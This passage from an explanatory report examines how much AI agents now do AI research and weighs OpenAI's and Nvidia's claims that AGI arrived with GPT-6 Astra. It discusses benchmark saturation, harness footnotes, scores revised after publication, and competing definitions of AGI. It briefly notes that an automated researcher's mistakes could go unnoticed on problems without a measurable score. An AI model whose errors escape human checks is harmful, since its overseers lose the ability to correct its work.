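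The share was below 1% in February, according to Mint, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March. The rise was very fast by either account, but the share of work doesn't measure how much Claude contributed to progress. If Claude took over a hundred routine tasks and people kept the one decision that mattered most, the index could be high while the research still depended on people.

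The 26% is also self-reported, and Anthropic describes the index as a prototype. Anthropic derived the figure from internal records such as Slack messages, which outsiders can't see. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that public evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly, which would help, especially if outside evaluators could check the ratings.

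### Who did which part of the research

The table divides research into four parts and shows who did each. The entries for the two company figures show what the definitions allow, because actual tasks vary.

| Case | Choosing the question | Designing the test | Carrying it out | Judging the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished papers | The original authors | The agent, poorly | The agent | The original authors, after AI reviews |
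| Weak-to-strong training | Researchers | Researchers set the score | Agents, including the choice of method | The score |
| Ten alignment failures | Researchers | Researchers chose the benchmarks | Agents, including the choice of method | The score and automatic checks |
| OpenAI's research intern | People | People define the task | The agent, often with help | People |
| Work that Claude "leads" | A person, in a high-level prompt | Mostly Claude | Mostly Claude | A human supervisor |

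Agents carried out research without step-by-step instructions in all five cases, though OpenAI's often needed help. In both Anthropic experiments they also invented the methods, a creative part of research, but people decided what counted as success. The agents designed the whole test themselves only in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, and the original authors objected most strongly to its design.

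People chose the overall question every time. Nobody asked AI to choose one, so these cases don't show whether it can. Some evidence suggests that models are getting better at smaller choices. gentic.news reports Anthropic figures in which the best model chose a better next step than the human researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The strength of this evidence depends on which sessions Anthropic picked and who judged which step was better. A model can also choose sensible next steps within a project it should have abandoned.

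How much this limits AI research depends on how often answers to research questions can be scored. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much progress at leading companies relies on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined measures. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because good benchmarks already existed, which served much the same purpose as Lean's proof checker in mathematics. They contrast these with harder problems that have no comparable measure, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. An automated researcher could be dangerous on such problems because people might not notice its mistakes.

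## How AI companies use "general" in the launch of GPT-6 Astra and elsewhere

OpenAI did not claim to have built AGI when it announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and the announcement uses "AGI" only in the names of benchmarks. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters the same day that he personally believed AGI had arrived. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that it had. Most public debate has been about those remarks, but the announcement is more useful for testing the claim that advanced AI can solve any problem without detailed instructions, because it includes scores and testing conditions.

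### What OpenAI claimed in writing

OpenAI calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". It says Astra "saturates" three benchmarks, meaning it scores too close to the maximum for them to measure further progress. These are FrontierMath Tier 4 (98%, rounded from 97.6%), ARC-AGI-3 (99.9%) and ExploitBench (100%), which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

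A model can get a perfect score on a benchmark without mastering the subject. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have encountered the benchmark's older flaws before the test. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws that had come to light in the previous three months, and Astra scored 39%. Some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, so the drop doesn't prove that Astra had seen the old ones, but it does show that a perfect score can reveal little about how a model will do on new problems of the same kind.

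One of OpenAI's own tables is also hard to reconcile with "most intelligent". On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, Astra scored 61.2, barely above its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol (60.9) and below Anthropic's Opus 5 (63.1) and Fable 5.1 (65.7). Artificial Analysis soon replaced that version of the index with a harder one, but results on individual tests help explain the small overall gain, because Astra improved greatly on some tasks and got worse on others. According to TNW, it gained about 80 points on long knowledge-work tasks and lost about as many on a test weighted by economic value. These points are Elo ratings, which come from chess and are based on head-to-head comparisons. On the usual scale, a model with an 80-point lead wins about 61% of comparisons. Astra also did worse than Sol on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over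 long documents.

### Instructions that leave room for interpretation

OpenAI's written claim about instructions is much more modest than the popular one. OpenAI writes that Astra is better than earlier models at "making the right call" when a request is open to interpretation. Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks a question if the answer could change the result. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it can ask while continuing work that doesn't depend on the answer. If nobody replies, it makes sensible assumptions about small matters and waits for an answer on important ones.

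This is close to the rule that an agent should ask when a wrong guess would, on average, do more harm than the interruption. Questions also cause less delay when the agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. Suppose a sales report has ten parts and only one depends on which quarter the manager meant. If the agent works on the other nine while it waits, the question delays one part instead of all ten.

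This describes good behaviour, but OpenAI illustrates it with a few examples and doesn't measure it. Of the 40 rows of scores in the announcement, OpenAI presents only ARC-AGI-3 as a test of how the model handles missing instructions. It also gives no result for GDPval, its own test of paid professional work. The best independent evidence comes from the PersonaCUABench experiment, in which simulated users rephrased requests. Astra's performance fell about as much from the rewording as other models' did.

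### The footnotes

The announcement's ARC-AGI-3 row lists 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, but these scores come from two different harnesses. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it ran Astra with its own harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance". The footnote omits Astra's score of 62.7% on the harness used for the other two models.

According to another footnote, OpenAI gave Astra an extra developer message for FrontierCode, a programming benchmark. A developer message is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. This one resembles part of the message that Astra gets in Codex, and its contents fit the parts of an instruction that this report distinguishes.

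| What the message supplies | Instruction, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Goal | Produce clean code that the project can accept |
| Method | Read the project's instructions, and look at nearby code, tests and documentation |
| Limits | Don't add needless test files or complexity, and don't tidy unrelated code |
| Check | Follow the project's established conventions |

OpenAI says it did not tune the message for the benchmark, which seems plausible because the advice would suit almost any project. But an experienced programmer would not normally need a reminder to leave unrelated code alone. A Codex user who types one line and gets good code may think Astra needed only that line, when OpenAI had already supplied other instructions.

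OpenAI doesn't report Astra's score without the message, so it's unclear how much the instructions helped. With them, Astra scored 64.5% on the larger version of the test and 53.3% on the main one, just behind Anthropic's Fable 5 on both (64.9% and 53.5%).

OpenAI also notes that every score is "the maximum at any effort", where effort is how much a model reasons before it answers. Picking the best of several runs can raise a score by chance. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, effort makes no difference, and a company tries six effort settings. A single run would typically score within about five points of 50%, but the best of the six would average about 56%. The effect is smaller on tests with more tasks, and a model may really do better at one setting. Still, a customer who uses one setting for everything shouldn't expect the best score on every test.

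### Scores that changed after publication

OpenAI published the announcement shortly after 2 p.m. New York time, withdrew it for reasons it would not disclose, and reposted it later that afternoon with different numbers. Forlini (2026) compared archived versions of the page in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. The last column below combines her findings with figures from a later version of the announcement.

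| Model and test | First version | Changed to | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Sol, ExploitBench with recent flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83%, then 87.8% |
| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Fable 5.1, health questions | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
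| Opus 5, health questions | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the harness and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. That explains the smaller changes, but a competitor's mathematics score dropped by almost ten points, which is more than normal variation.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suggested to Forlini that the changes could reflect "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores. The later figures only weakly support this, because five of the eight scores returned to their original values and two of the three lasting changes favoured Anthropic. But the version most people could read on launch day had the flattering hallucination rate and the low score for Fable 5.1, and many readers won't have checked again.

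Reuel and Hardy's complaint about missing details seems stronger. They found that OpenAI's technical report on Astra gave hardly any information about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. The 4.2% appears to measure how often Astra makes false claims about its own abilities, since OpenAI describes a threefold improvement on that. On Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for Sol. The two figures measure different things, and a reader who saw only the 4.2% could easily take it for the share of Astra's answers that contain an error.

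The ARC-AGI-3 score also changed, from 98.6% in the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists to 99.9% in the published version. ARC Prize measured 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at the "high" setting, one or two steps lower, so OpenAI probably just replaced the maximum-effort result with the best one.

### What Brockman and Huang meant by AGI

Reports differ on how firmly Brockman claimed AGI at the launch briefing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), he told reporters that Astra qualifies. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he gave this as his personal belief and left users to judge. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes a report of his answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract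 and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Siegler concludes that the term has become a marketing term.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman linked the start of the "AGI era" to computer use, the ability to operate software through the screen as a person does. He explained why in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. Until recently, an AI could work with a program only if someone had built a connector for it, and many programs had no way to attach one. A model that can read a screen and use a mouse and keyboard can in principle work with any program that people can, so Brockman describes computer use as almost a "universal connector".

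This is a good but limited argument about breadth. A person can now give Astra a task in an obscure accounting program without first hiring an engineer. But being able to use every control in the program doesn't mean Astra knows which ones the task requires.

Stratechery's interviewer also asked whether AGI requires a model that keeps learning after its training ends. Brockman replied that it matters whether the system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, but not whether it stores memories inside the model or in written notes. Hendrycks and colleagues take the opposite position in their scored definition of AGI. Brockman's test is useful to someone who wants to know what a product can do, but he didn't say how well a system must do to pass. He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

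Huang's post of 6 September said "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra, but *La AGI ha llegado* (Expansión, 2026) notes that he gave no definition or further evidence. In March he had said on Lex Fridman's podcast that AI had already achieved AGI, defined as the ability to build a company worth $1 billion. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes this definition to Huang, but Fortune (2026) had earlier reported that Fridman proposed it.

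A company's value is a poor measure of generality, and so is the $100 billion profit threshold once reported in OpenAI's contract. According to TechSpot, Huang also said on an earnings call in August that AGI was a senseless goal and had already arrived for certain tasks. But every sense of "general" that researchers use requires more than ability at certain tasks.

Huang's company sells the chips that trained Astra, so he benefits if people believe him. Brockman similarly benefits if OpenAI succeeds. These incentives are a reason to ask both men for evidence, though they don't make their claims false.

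### Replies from researchers

On the day Astra launched, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", TNW reports. OpenAI's announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation praising Astra for effectively reaching human parity on ARC-AGI-3, but it doesn't include the foundation's reservation.

Marcus (2026), who has a reputation as a sceptic, found the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He felt vindicated that it builds symbolic descriptions of the games it plays, an approach he has defended for years. His main doubt was how robust that ability is. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can verify the answer and to have many problems with open-ended, real-world work. The results in mathematics and business described earlier fit that expectation, though most of the evidence on business comes from older models.

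Three days later, Marcus replied to Huang by pointing to ten tasks from a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The two agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that success on eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. If AI manages eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000.

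| Level, according to Marcus and Brundage | Tasks, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; understand a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most capable people | Write prize-worthy books; write Oscar-worthy screenplays; make Nobel-worthy discoveries; translate mathematical proofs into a form that software can check |

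According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, Marcus estimated that Astra might manage one or two of the ten. His estimate is informal, and a panel of judges would decide the result under the bet.

The list is a reasonable test of breadth, but it is very hard. An AI can fail only two tasks, so it must succeed at two or more of the four in the last row, and hardly anyone has done even one of those. Roytburg is plainly wrong to present the list, which includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, as things that a well-educated adult can do. The list also doesn't test whether an AI can succeed without preparation. Marcus and Brundage allow roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work on each task, so engineers could adapt a system a good deal and still win the bet.

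The AGI Society, a research organisation, assessed Astra against a wider range of proposed tests in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). They include Turing's imitation game and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The paper finds that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI and that nobody has tried some of the proposed ones directly on Astra. For the imitation game, it relies on evidence from earlier GPT models.

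The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of several systems. A company whose models can each do one impressive thing has not necessarily built a single model that can do them all. For example, a stronger internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced within days of Huang's post. Astra only translated and checked the proof, so finding it should not count as Astra's achievement, despite the timing of the announcement.

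After using Astra, Ben Goertzel complains that it only does faster what he could do himself, though Musser adds that it does let Goertzel get more done. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg about a similar experience with the older GPT-5.6. He asked it to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded, but he had to sit "babysitting it for three hours". His request was short and left out the method, as in the popular claim, yet he still had to supervise. Both are single anecdotes, but they describe a drawback that benchmark scores don't measure.

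### A consultancy that agrees with Huang

The research company Forrester defended the claim that AGI had arrived by applying a definition it had written a year earlier. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* defines AGI as software that can pursue goals on its own across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Forrester accuses critics like Marcus of moving the standard towards superintelligence. That criticism has some merit for the ten tasks, and Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria in advance.

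However, Forrester concludes only that Astra has reached the first of four stages, "competent AGI", which it describes as working effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". A good tax program supervised by an accountant would come fairly close to fitting this description, which omits both the breadth and the independence in Forrester's own definition.

Forrester's evidence is also thin. It comes mostly from ARC-AGI-3, where Forrester cites Astra's 62.7% score together with the claim that Astra wrote its own software libraries during play. ARC Prize observed those libraries in a different setup from the one that produced the score, and that setup let Astra run code. Collaboration is the criterion closest to working from incomplete instructions, and Forrester concedes that today's models don't reliably clarify goals with people.

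### Other words for the same ambition

AI companies don't share a vocabulary, and even people within one company may disagree. At Google, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Demis Hassabis disagree over whether AGI has arrived. Agüera y Arcas uses the term to mean breadth at any level of performance, while Hassabis uses it to mean the ability to do everything that people can do at their best. Agüera y Arcas also told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superhuman intelligence, or are asking whether a machine is conscious.

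Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI". In 2024 he described it as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that can work independently for days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary, as a capable employee would. This description is more demanding than most definitions of AGI but more realistic about instructions, because Amodei expects even a system this capable to ask what people want.

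Sam Altman dismissed the term AGI in August 2025, but eight months later he restated OpenAI's mission around it, still without defining it. Brockman's phrase "mission concept" describes that use fairly well, since a company can work towards a vague goal for years even though nobody can test whether it has reached it.

### What OpenAI still tells its own models

A company's instructions to its own models can be better evidence than its descriptions of them. Over the past year, OpenAI's staff painstakingly wrote "skills", reusable instructions that show a model how the company likes things done. Brockman told Stratechery that a number of these now make Astra's work worse, because it finds better approaches than the ones they prescribe. He compared them to training wheels, which help at first but later hold a rider back.

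This is one of the stronger pieces of evidence for the popular claim, since OpenAI had no obvious reason to write instructions it didn't need. It also fits Anthropic's report from its April experiment that overly specific directions made research agents less effective. But Brockman gave no figures, and he was promoting the model. He said that only some of the skills had become harmful, and he still recommends writing skills and building firm controls on what an AI may do.

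The instructions he describes as harmful are about method. The developer message for FrontierCode still includes the goal and the limits, and the little method it contains is mostly about where to find the context. OpenAI also promotes Astra's ability to follow templates and a writing style that the customer has to provide. OpenAI therefore seems to be giving fewer step-by-step directions while still specifying what it wants and what Astra should leave alone.

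OpenAI could test this by running Astra on the same tasks with the full instructions, then removing the goal, the method, the context and the limits one at a time. If Brockman is right, removing the method would do little harm or even help, while removing any of the others would lower the score.

### How to read a claim of general ability

Five questions help in judging claims like these. A good example to practise on is the claim in TNW that an Nvidia harness took Opus 5 "from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level".

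1. **Whose definition is it?** The sentence doesn't mention AGI. Anyone who cites it as evidence of AGI has to choose a definition, and ARC Prize's own requires learning any skill as efficiently as people do.
2. **Which tasks did the system do?** Anyone can study the 25 public games in advance, so clearing those would be much less impressive than clearing the private ones.
3. **What did people supply?** The harness might only help Opus 5 remember its own moves, or it might contain strategies that Nvidia's engineers wrote for this kind of game.
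4. **Which harness produced each number?** Opus 5 got its 30.2% on ARC Prize's Standard harness. That score also counts moves, while "clearing every level" counts only finished levels. A model that cleared every level with twice as many moves as the human baseline would score 25%, which is lower than 30.2%.
5. **Who measured it?** ARC Prize measured the 30.2%. If only Nvidia measured the other result, others should repeat it before anyone relies on it.
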